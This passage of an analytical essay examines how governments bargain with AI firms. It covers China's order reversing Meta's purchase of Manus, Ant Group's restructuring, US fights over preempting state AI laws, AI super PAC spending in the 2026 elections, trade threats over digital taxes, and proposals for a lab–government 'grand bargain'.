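Fortune (2026) reported that Meta announced the purchase in December and said Manus would close its operations in China. On paper, that would leave an American-owned company in Singapore with no business in China. Chinese state media described the move as a "bath", meaning the company had washed off its origins to escape regulation.

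### Beijing undoes the sale

In January 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce announced that it would check whether the deal complied with the rules on export control, technology transfer and overseas investment. Those grounds come from The Machine Herald's *China's NDRC Orders Meta to Unwind $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026), a weak source because an AI model wrote it. DeepLearning.AI reports that a different agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), opened a security review that month over data transfers and foreign ownership. The two agencies jointly run China's security reviews of foreign investment, so both accounts may be right.

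The NDRC summoned Xiao and Ji in March, questioned them about possible breaches of the foreign investment rules, and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country* (2026) adds that they could still travel inside the country. Both agencies were repeating a single *Financial Times* report with unnamed sources, but Lianhe Zaobao later reported, citing its own source, that officials had restricted both men's travel and since lifted the limits.

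In a one-line order on 27 April, the NDRC said it would "prohibit foreign investment in Manus in accordance with laws and regulations" and required the parties to withdraw Meta's $2 billion acquisition of the company (Crellin, 2026). The order gave no reasons beyond those unspecified laws, and Chinese regulators rarely reverse a completed transaction (Quartz, 2026).

Beijing at first allowed only several weeks to reverse the acquisition and restore Manus's Chinese assets to their original state (The Next Web, *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China's block*), but the process took much longer. Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by 12 June (Lee, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, 2026). In mid-August regulators still had to give the plan final approval, and officials were preparing to lift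 the travel ban (RTP, *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*, 2026, citing the *Financial Times*). Manus was independent again under its founders at the start of September (Caixin, *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses*, 2026).

Tencent, HSG (formerly Sequoia China) and other investors bought Meta's shares back. On 8 October the parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million in new money. The lead investors were Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. The round valued the company at $4 billion including the new money, so without it Manus was worth up to

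$4.0 billion − $0.5 billion = $3.5 billion,

or as much as 75% more than Meta had paid. Nobody has published the price of the buyback. If the investors paid roughly what Meta had paid, the order transferred a large paper gain from an American owner to a mostly Chinese group. Lianhe Zaobao's account of the buyback comes from one person close to the deal, who called it a win for several parties. Meta got its money back, but may not see it that way.

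As far as public reports show, this had not changed by early December 2026. Manus keeps its overseas head office in Singapore, but all 17 jobs it advertised in October were in Beijing.

### How the order reached a company in Singapore

The order rested on China's Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, which took effect in 2021. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, believes this was their first publicly reported use to prohibit a foreign acquisition in AI. The Measures cover direct and indirect foreign investment in China. A buyer must notify the authorities before it takes control of a business in an important field, and the listed fields include "key technologies", internet services and information technology. Control means owning more than half the shares or being able to materially influence the business's decisions, staff, finances or technology. The authorities have 15 working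 days for a preliminary review, 30 for a general one and 60 for a special one, which they can extend. They can then clear the deal, attach conditions or prohibit it, and a prohibition can include an order to restore the earlier position.

Manus's holding company was no longer Chinese, so the reviewers had to look past it. Zhou, who practises in Beijing, calls this "substance over form", meaning that reviewers consider where the company developed its core technology, where its key people come from, and where its data and research are. O'Melveny noticed that the order refers to the Manus "project" and not to any legal entity. In the Tokios Tokelės case, by contrast, the arbitrators looked only at where the company was registered.

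China's rules on technology exports were a second possible obstacle. They let companies export some technologies freely, require a licence for others, and ban the export of the rest. A transfer through an investment or a technical partnership counts as an export. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing added recommendation algorithms and some AI interfaces to the list that needs a licence. China's Export Control Law, from the same year, also covers controlled items that Chinese citizens supply to foreigners.

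Manus's trouble may therefore have started before Meta appeared. Its engineers had built the product in Beijing and Wuhan, so moving the code to Singapore in July 2025 could itself have needed a licence. It may not have, because software that coordinates several models doesn't clearly match any entry on the list. This might explain why Beijing's final order relied on the investment rules, where "key technologies" is a much broader term, but that is a guess. The motives Zhou lists (technology, data, talent and an apparent attempt to evade regulation) are also inferred, since the NDRC gave none.

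The legal theory would have had little effect if nobody had complied. Meta had a reason to comply, since Chinese companies bought about $18 billion of its advertising in 2024, roughly 11% of its revenue. The founders were in Beijing. They had been living in Singapore when they were summoned, and perhaps went because they had families, colleagues or property in China, or because they expected to talk their way out of the problem.

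Beijing has since made it harder for others to leave. According to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have faced travel restrictions since earlier in 2026. In September officials began telling some founders and executives that their spouses and children also need approval to go abroad, even for short trips. According to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), separate rules in force since 15 September allow exit bans for people who break technology import and export regulations. Analysts told CNA's *'No problem at all'* (2026) that these rules mostly put existing practice into writing but give officials more power over sensitive travel.

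### What the model would have predicted

Manus should have been safe according to the alternatives prediction, because its engineers had already moved, its customers were abroad, and it had a rich foreign buyer. It also earned little or nothing in China, so it should have been safe judging by the share of profits earned at home, which separated HSBC from the American banks in 2008.

That measure leaves out people. A home government can hold a founder who has no factory in the country, and founders keep their citizenship when their company registers elsewhere. This matters more for AI companies than it did for banks, because much of what a buyer pays for is the knowledge of a few engineers. In terms of the earlier worked example, Beijing reduced the firm's outside option to zero after the firm believed it had already taken that option.

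The model's prediction about timing fits only slightly better. Beijing tightened its terms after Manus had succeeded, as the model predicts. But it let the company leave in July 2025 without public objection and stepped in when a large American company bought it, so the buyer's identity explains the timing better than sunk investment does. The Decoder reports that observers also saw the order partly as a bargaining chip before the May summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. If it was only that, Beijing would probably have traded it away at the summit or soon after, but regulators were still supervising the unwinding of the deal in August.

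Beijing's actions also did not fit the escalation prediction. It asked for no tax or shares and went straight to controlling who may own the company. Ownership still changed substantially, because money from mostly Chinese investors replaced Meta's.

### Ant Group, which could not leave

Ant Group, the financial technology company behind the payment app Alipay, fits Vernon's timing better. Ant was an affiliate of Alibaba, and Alibaba's co-founder, Jack Ma, was its controlling shareholder. For years regulators let it expand with little interference. By 2020 Alipay had about a billion users, nearly all of Ant's business was in China, and the company was about to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong. It expected to raise at least $34 billion, more than any company had ever raised in an initial public offering, at a valuation of more than $300 billion.

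On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma gave a speech in Shanghai that accused Chinese banks of having a pawnshop mentality and criticised financial regulation. Regulators summoned him on 2 November. The next day, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant Group's listing.

The regulators also had a serious financial concern. Ant's platform had arranged about 2.15 trillion yuan of outstanding loans by mid-2020, but Ant had funded only about 2% of them itself, leaving banks with most of the risk. Draft rules published on the day of Ma's summons would have required online lenders to fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. If every loan had counted as joint, Ant's share would have risen from 43 billion yuan to 645 billion (nearly $100 billion), well over twice what the listing would have raised. Ma's speech may explain the timing of the suspension,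 but regulators were already going to change the economics of the business whose shares investors were about to buy.

The restructuring took almost three years:

- In April 2021 regulators told Ant to become a financial holding company, under the central bank's supervision.
- A firm that belongs to the city of Hangzhou took 10% of Ant's consumer lending subsidiary as the subsidiary raised capital at the end of 2022.
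- In January 2023 Ma gave up control, and his share of the votes fell from more than 50% to about 6%.
- In July 2023 regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries about 7.1 billion yuan, close to $1 billion.

That month Ant offered to buy back some of its shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, a quarter of its value before the suspension. It remained a private company.

Ant had invested everything in one country and could not leave, so the state tightened its terms once the company was large, much as host governments did with mining companies. The order of events doesn't fit Vernon's model, however, because new conditions came first, then a small public stake and finally the fine, whereas his host governments usually began by demanding more money. The state did not need to seize Ant to remove its controlling shareholder.

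### Steering instead of seizure

Beijing later tried to repair relations with private business. In February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs, including Ma, and in May the Private Economy Promotion Law took effect. The law describes private firms as an important part of the economy and promises them equal access to markets. Officials may expropriate property or restrict a person's freedom only within their legal powers and procedures, and they must pay fair compensation for expropriation. None of this would have helped Manus, because a security order or exit ban that follows its own statute also complies with the 2025 law.

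The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has little need to nationalise AI labs because it can already steer them. A lab must pass a security assessment and register its model with the internet regulator before it offers a chatbot to the Chinese public. This has been compulsory since August 2023, almost three years before Washington designed a voluntary equivalent, although the Chinese assessment has focused largely on political content. State-owned companies are also big customers and partners of the labs. The agency that oversees the largest of these companies has urged them to invest in computing, and the current five-year plan provides for public purchase and leasing of computing power and for national monitoring of it. A lab short of chips therefore has good reason to stay on friendly terms with whoever allocates computing power.

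Under these tools, the lab keeps its owners and its competitors. The article predicts harsher measures only in exceptional conditions, such as a war over Taiwan, a serious AI accident, or an indispensable lab that resists guidance. Another possible trigger is a lab that uses foreign computing or a foreign ownership structure in a way Beijing finds unacceptable. Manus came close to that, and Beijing responded with an order about one transaction, which supports the article's view that Beijing would resort to formal seizure only after trying many other measures.

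Chinese labs publish powerful open models, apparently with the state's approval. The Next Web's *China would not let Meta keep Manus* describes the policy as letting models, but not companies, leave the country. A published model spreads Chinese technology abroad while the team that can build the next one stays in China.

### The cost in talent

The main argument against tighter control is that it would drive away the researchers Beijing wants to keep. The Cairo Review makes this argument about China's best labs, which also need commercial customers, contact with foreign researchers and room to experiment. Chinese policy documents strongly emphasize pay, mobility and attracting talent, which suggests that officials see the danger.

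Control may also affect where people start companies. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, said the lesson for founders was that "if you start in China, you stay in China", according to IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*. A founder could draw the opposite conclusion and start somewhere else. Suppose that hiring in China saves a new company s, that there is a chance q of a foreign offer, and that the offer would be worth L more than the best domestic one. If Beijing is sure to block a foreign sale, the founder does better to start abroad when

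q × L > s.

With invented figures of s = $30 million, q = 10% and L = $800 million, the expected loss is $80 million, which is more than s, so the founder leaves. If Chinese investors would pay nearly as much as foreigners, so that L is only $200 million, the expected loss falls to $20 million, which is less than s, and the founder stays.

On this reasoning, the damage depends on how deep the domestic market is, and the evidence from Manus is fairly reassuring for Beijing. Investors valued the company above Meta's price. Xiao said more than a thousand people sent CVs within a day of the launch of Manus 2.0 in September.

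I don't find this conclusive. The applicants wanted to work for a famous company, and we can't infer anything from their numbers about founders who have quietly registered their next company in California. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter described a chilling effect on Chinese founders, but it will take years to show up in any count of companies. Beijing's travel curbs aren't conclusive either, because they may keep researchers in the country but also persuade students abroad not to come home. Beijing's decision to impose them suggests it expects some people to leave if they can.

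### Courts, open dispute and exit

Anthropic publicly refused its government and filed two lawsuits, whereas Manus complied. In August, Manus said only that it had to separate from Meta to meet regulatory requirements "in certain regions". Suing would have been nearly pointless, because security review decisions are final under China's Foreign Investment Law.

A president's decision in an American review of a foreign takeover is also largely beyond challenge, but courts can review the procedure. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit ruled that Ralls, a company with two Chinese owners, was entitled to see the unclassified evidence behind an order to give up its wind farms in Oregon. The United States and China differ less in the case of the June 2026 export order, which the Commerce Department did not publish or explain.

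| | Pentagon's measures against Anthropic | US export order against Anthropic | China's order on Manus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons given | Four-page memo, later tested in court | None in public | None |
| Legal challenge | Two lawsuits, with opposite results | None | Decision final by law |
| First relief | Court order after 27 days | Controls lifted after 18 days of talks | None; the sale was reversed |
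| Company leaders' travel | Free | Free | Two founders barred from leaving for about five months |

The lawsuits helped Anthropic even where it lost, because they put officials' emails and memos on the record, and outsiders can use these to check the Pentagon's stated reasons. There is no comparable record for Manus, and most of what is known about the March meeting comes from anonymous sources.

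The United States and China differ most in how freely people can leave. The US government also restricts what its citizens do abroad. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to help certain advanced Chinese chip factories, wherever they live. But an American engineer who dislikes the government's terms can resign and join a lab in London. Dario Amodei could travel freely while his company was suing the Pentagon, but during the same five months Xiao Hong could not return to his company's head office.

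## Political influence at home and government backing abroad

Vernon's model takes the government's aims as given, and the company bargains only about how much to give up. An American company can also try to change what Washington wants, by paying for advertisements against a hostile candidate or helping to write the law that will govern it.

The worked example at the start gives a rough idea of what this could be worth. A state that valued a quarter of each unit its firm earned took about 4.3 after the investment. If campaign money and lobbying raised that weight from 0.25 to 0.4, the state would take

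13 × (1 − 0.8) / (2 × 0.6) = 2.2,

or half as much, although neither side's outside option had changed.

In 2025 and 2026, people in the American AI industry tried to change the government's aims in a fight over whether states may regulate AI. They disagreed about what those aims should be, so they spent much of their money opposing each other.

### State laws and the attempts to override them

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so some states have written their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois measure, SB 315, are similar. Colorado's 2024 AI Act instead dealt with discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan.

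Many developers would prefer a single national rulebook. Overriding state AI laws with a federal one, called preemption, normally takes an act of Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican leaders were circulating similar language that November. It did not pass either.

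Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the order directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and that it cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel a state law.

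Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies mostly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. This is the clearest case of a firm and its government together getting a state to back down, though many people in Colorado, including the governor, had wanted to soften the act since 2024.

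AI firms also wrote proposals for Congress. On 2 June OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would adopt the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois measures and override those state laws. The company called this "reverse federalism". Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warned that Congress could override the state laws at once, while the federal tests meant to replace them do not exist yet and may take years to develop. On 10 June Anthropic proposed a stricter system in which the government could block or reverse a release.

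That same week in early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act is narrower than Trump's order. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would not affect general law or protections for children.

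After the November elections Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", which would set only a national minimum. If the federal law required developers to report an incident within 15 days, a state could still require a report within 3 days but could not allow 30 days. That would be a poor result for a company that wanted one set of rules, because each state could still write stricter ones.

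By the end of November, neither the task force nor the commission's theory had led to a court ruling, and Congress had passed nothing. All pending bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

### Who may pay for an election

US law bars foreign nationals from contributing to any federal, state or local election or spending money to influence one. The ban covers foreign governments, companies based abroad, and individuals who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. A Canadian lawyer and a doctor, both working in New York on temporary visas, challenged it and lost in 2011, and the Supreme Court affirmed the ruling. The American subsidiary of a foreign company may spend its American earnings on elections only if no foreign national takes part in the decision. In 2022 the Federal Election Commission fined the steel company Zekelman Industries $975,000 because its Canadian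 owner had helped direct $1.75 million to a committee that supported Trump.

American companies have much more freedom. In *Citizens United* (2010) the Supreme Court held that they may spend without limit on independent political advertising. They usually do so through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with a candidate. A company cannot give money directly to a candidate for Congress. It can only set up a committee that its employees fund, as Anthropic did in April 2026. Each employee may give at most $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). A separate law bars federal contractors from contributing to federal campaigns, which may be one reason so much of the AI money came from executives and investors.

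A foreign AI company such as France's Mistral can therefore hire lobbyists in Washington, but it cannot buy an advertisement against a congressman. The right to buy one is among the few advantages home firms have over Vernon's multinationals that are written explicitly into law.

### What the AI money bought

The industry's main political committee is Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and one national rulebook. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. The committee planned to spend $125 million in 2026 (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*), but it still had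 just over $20 million after the elections.

Its rival is Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards and opposes overriding state laws unless a strong federal standard replaces them. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says that the group may use both gifts only for public education and policy work, not to influence elections. The gifts could still help campaigns indirectly, since a group with $40 million for education can spend more of its other money on them. Most of the network's money came from elsewhere. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, when Anthropic had given only its first $20 million. Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

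Altogether, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Some of the races with the clearest results were these:

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two House seats in Texas, Republican primaries | About $747,000 for one candidate, $511,000 for the other | None reported | Both won their nominations |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the Republican primary | None reported | Won the primary, lost in November |
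| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | More than $8.1m against Alex Bores | About $15m for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1m–$4.8m for Darline Graham | None reported | Graham lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | None reported | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the Republican primary | Won the primary, lost in November |
| Colorado 8th District | None reported | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |

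The Texas sums come from The Texas Tribune (2026), and most of the others come from Stan and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The South Carolina sum is a range because Stan and White give different figures.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) counts $50.7 million that the two networks spent on primaries, of which $21.3 million, or 42%, went on Bores's New York primary. Leading the Future wanted to make an example of Bores, a state legislator who co-authored the RAISE Act, and he lost. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and he said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either company (Fortune, 2026).

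The two sides also disagree about what the defeat meant. In an article hosted by the campaign group Encode AI, Adam Kovacevich, who runs an industry association, called it an embarrassing loss for advocates of regulation. Brad Carson of Public First replied that the fight had made AI safety a prominent issue.

By autumn the committees had become cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Its largest spending in a close race supported Darline Graham, a Republican whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". On election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

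The spending may still have been rational, because the sums are tiny beside the value of the companies. A firm worth $850 billion, roughly OpenAI's valuation, would break even on $100 million of political spending if it cut by one percentage point the chance of a rule that would lower the firm's value by 1.2%. The election results also don't show how many members of Congress kept quiet about AI to avoid being targeted as Bores was. But if the spending was meant to frighten them, the November results presumably made them less afraid.

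### Allies who change their minds or lose power

Political donations also did not provide reliable protection from the president. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports Trump. The administration still restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June 2026, although it did so through a request rather than a legal order like the one it had sent Anthropic.

Musk's experience is a stronger test. He spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump in 2024. When they fell out in June 2025, Trump threatened the same day to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. Officials then reviewed the contracts of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and according to press reports concluded that the Pentagon and NASA could not do without most of them. SpaceX's rockets protected the contracts after Musk's political spending had failed to, as the technology prediction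 would suggest.

An alliance with one party can also become a liability when the other gains power. Democrats won control of Congress in November (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). They had courted Silicon Valley for most of the previous few decades. Michael Scherer of *The Atlantic*, quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats' Sudden Revulsion Toward Big Tech* (2026), thinks the party's turn against technology companies began at Trump's second inauguration, where their billionaire owners sat behind him, and that Trump's hostility to AI regulation completed it. Data centres and fear for jobs would probably have lost the industry some Democratic support in any case, but the alliance with Trump made it easier to blame the same people for both.

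The president is still friendly to the industry and can veto bills. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the veto to force the new Congress towards lighter rules. The veto helps the companies against new federal laws but not against state laws, because a president can't pass legislation alone. To remove the state laws, the industry needs Congress, which is now less friendly than before even though the companies spent heavily to influence it.

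The firms failed to change Washington's aims partly because they disagreed with each other. OpenAI's leaders and Anthropic were both spending to influence the same government, and a legislator who displeased one could expect help from the other. Vernon's copper companies also disagreed, but they did not pay Chilean politicians to regulate each other.

### Washington against the French digital tax

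A home government can also take its firms' side against other countries. France introduced a 3% tax in July 2019 on what the largest technology companies earned there from online advertising and marketplaces. Most of the companies large enough to pay it were American.

The first Trump administration responded to France's digital services tax with an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to retaliate against foreign measures that unfairly burden its trade. In December 2019 the administration concluded that the tax discriminated against companies such as Google and Amazon, and it proposed duties of up to 100% on $2.4 billion of French goods, including champagne and cheese. If trade had stayed at the same volume, duties at the full rate would have come to more than five times the roughly €400 million that France expected from the tax in its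 first year.

France and the United States agreed a truce in January 2020, and France put off collecting the tax while governments negotiated an international replacement. When those talks stalled, Washington announced duties of 25% on $1.3 billion of French goods but suspended them. It never charged them, even after France resumed collection in December 2020. In October 2021 the Biden administration settled with France, Britain, Italy, Spain and Austria. All five would keep their taxes until the international agreement took effect, and they promised companies a credit for part of what they paid in the meantime. By 2025 the agreement had not taken effect, and all five were still collecting.

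So the threat won American companies a delay of about a year and a conditional promise. The same tactic worked much better against Canada. On 27 June 2025, three days before the first payments on a similar Canadian tax were due, Trump broke off trade talks over it, and two days later Canada said it would scrap the tax. About three-quarters of Canada's exports go to the United States, compared with less than a tenth of France's, and France could also count on support from the rest of the European Union. France had better alternatives and conceded less, as the model predicts, although here both parties were governments.

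In the upper tier of Ramamurti's two-tier bargaining, the home government negotiates with the host on the firm's behalf. But Washington used threats more than treaties, and a threat lasts only as long as a president is interested in it. In August 2025 Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries with digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. The export limits would have helped Google at Nvidia's expense, so even a government that backs its technology firms has to choose among them.

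### A reason to stay on good terms

No company can force its government to make a trade threat. A firm may petition for a Section 301 investigation, but officials decide whether to open one and what to do with the result. Companies therefore have a reason to avoid quarrels with an administration whose help they may want later.

The prospect of government backing abroad is a weak reason for a company to stay on good terms with the president when the foreign measure applies to a whole industry. If Canada drops its tax, every American company benefits, including any that the White House dislikes. The reason is much stronger when a foreign regulator goes after one firm. In September 2025 the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, and Trump threatened a trade investigation the same day. The Commission did not withdraw the fine. But Google had the president's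 support, which a company on bad terms with him might not get.

AI labs face the same kind of risk. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue for developers of general-purpose models. For Anthropic, with annualised revenue near $47 billion in mid-2026, that would be

3% × $47 billion = $1.4 billion.

If good relations with Washington raised the company's chance of escaping such a fine by ten percentage points, they would be worth $140 million to it, more than a year of its Pentagon contract. The ten-point figure is only illustrative, and there is no public evidence that any lab has given way to its government for this reason. It would also have been odd for an administration that had penalized Anthropic as a security risk to defend it in Brussels.

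When a home government defends a company with tariffs, host governments have more reason to regard the company as an arm of that government. Foreign customers already had a similar reason for doubt after the June export order.

### The grand bargain

In their *Foreign Affairs* essay *The AI Grand Bargain*, Ben Buchanan and Tantum Collins (2025) proposed making this mutual dependence explicit. Both worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, and Buchanan discloses that he advises AI companies, including Anthropic. They argue that American labs have done well with little government involvement but are reaching the limits of what private companies can do alone.

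The labs need things that only the state can provide or make easier. One is electricity. Anthropic estimated that the United States would need 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. Another is foreign talent, since 70% of the top AI researchers working in the country between 2010 and 2021 were born abroad. The labs also need help against foreign spies who want to steal model weights, the numbers that encode a trained model, to avoid the cost of training. In return, the state needs the labs' help to use AI in defence and intelligence, and to understand a technology it is not inventing. The essay's model for this relationship is the nineteenth-century railroads, which private companies built while the government arranged permits and imposed safety standards.

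In some respects this describes the relationship better than Vernon's model does. A mining company has made most of its contribution once the mine is working, whereas a lab keeps producing new AI models that the government wants. Buchanan and Collins expect "constant renegotiation and rebalancing", much as Eden and her colleagues did in their revision of Vernon.

The bargain is weak because nobody enforces it. The essay warns American companies against training advanced models abroad, because an unhappy host could punish the United States "with the flick of a switch". It says much less about what Washington could do to a company at home. It also praises the Biden administration's safeguards against domestic surveillance as essential to earning developers' trust. Within months of the essay's publication, the Pentagon and Anthropic had broken off relations, partly over limits on surveillance.

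The home government may also be unable to keep its side of the bargain. Buchanan and Collins themselves complain that the Trump administration proposed a $100,000 fee on the visas that many foreign engineers use. Power and data centres depend partly on state and local governments, and 40 ballot measures went against data centres in November, so Washington can't promise local consent. A finished data centre is as immobile as a copper mine, so its owner could lose bargaining power to a county council, as in the original obsolescing bargain model.

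Critics object that such a partnership weakens oversight. Glickman, Kak and Myers West argue that the language of a race with China makes any restraint on corporate power seem unpatriotic. They add that promoting national monopolies has often failed to make countries more competitive. Their criticism applies most directly to unconditional support, whereas Buchanan and Collins want safety testing. But that testing would be voluntary, and a government that depends on a few labs for its defence will be reluctant to punish one that refuses.

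Khan's reading of OpenAI's blueprint shows how the details of a law could create the problem. The blueprint would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, to evaluate the most capable models before release. But CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release one if CAISI missed its deadline. CAISI would also develop its testing methods with the companies it was testing. Khan warns that a body that keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from whoever has the most technical knowledge, which in this field is the labs.

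Buchanan and Collins could reply that the alternative is a government that doesn't understand what it is regulating. Khan accepts that officials lack the necessary access, methods and staff, but doesn't think joint development is the only way to get them. There are only about five frontier labs, so the government could build its own team of examiners, which might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private auditors. The government would have to compete with the labs to hire these examiners. Without a law like the one OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want, the examiners would see unreleased models only when a lab agreed to show them.
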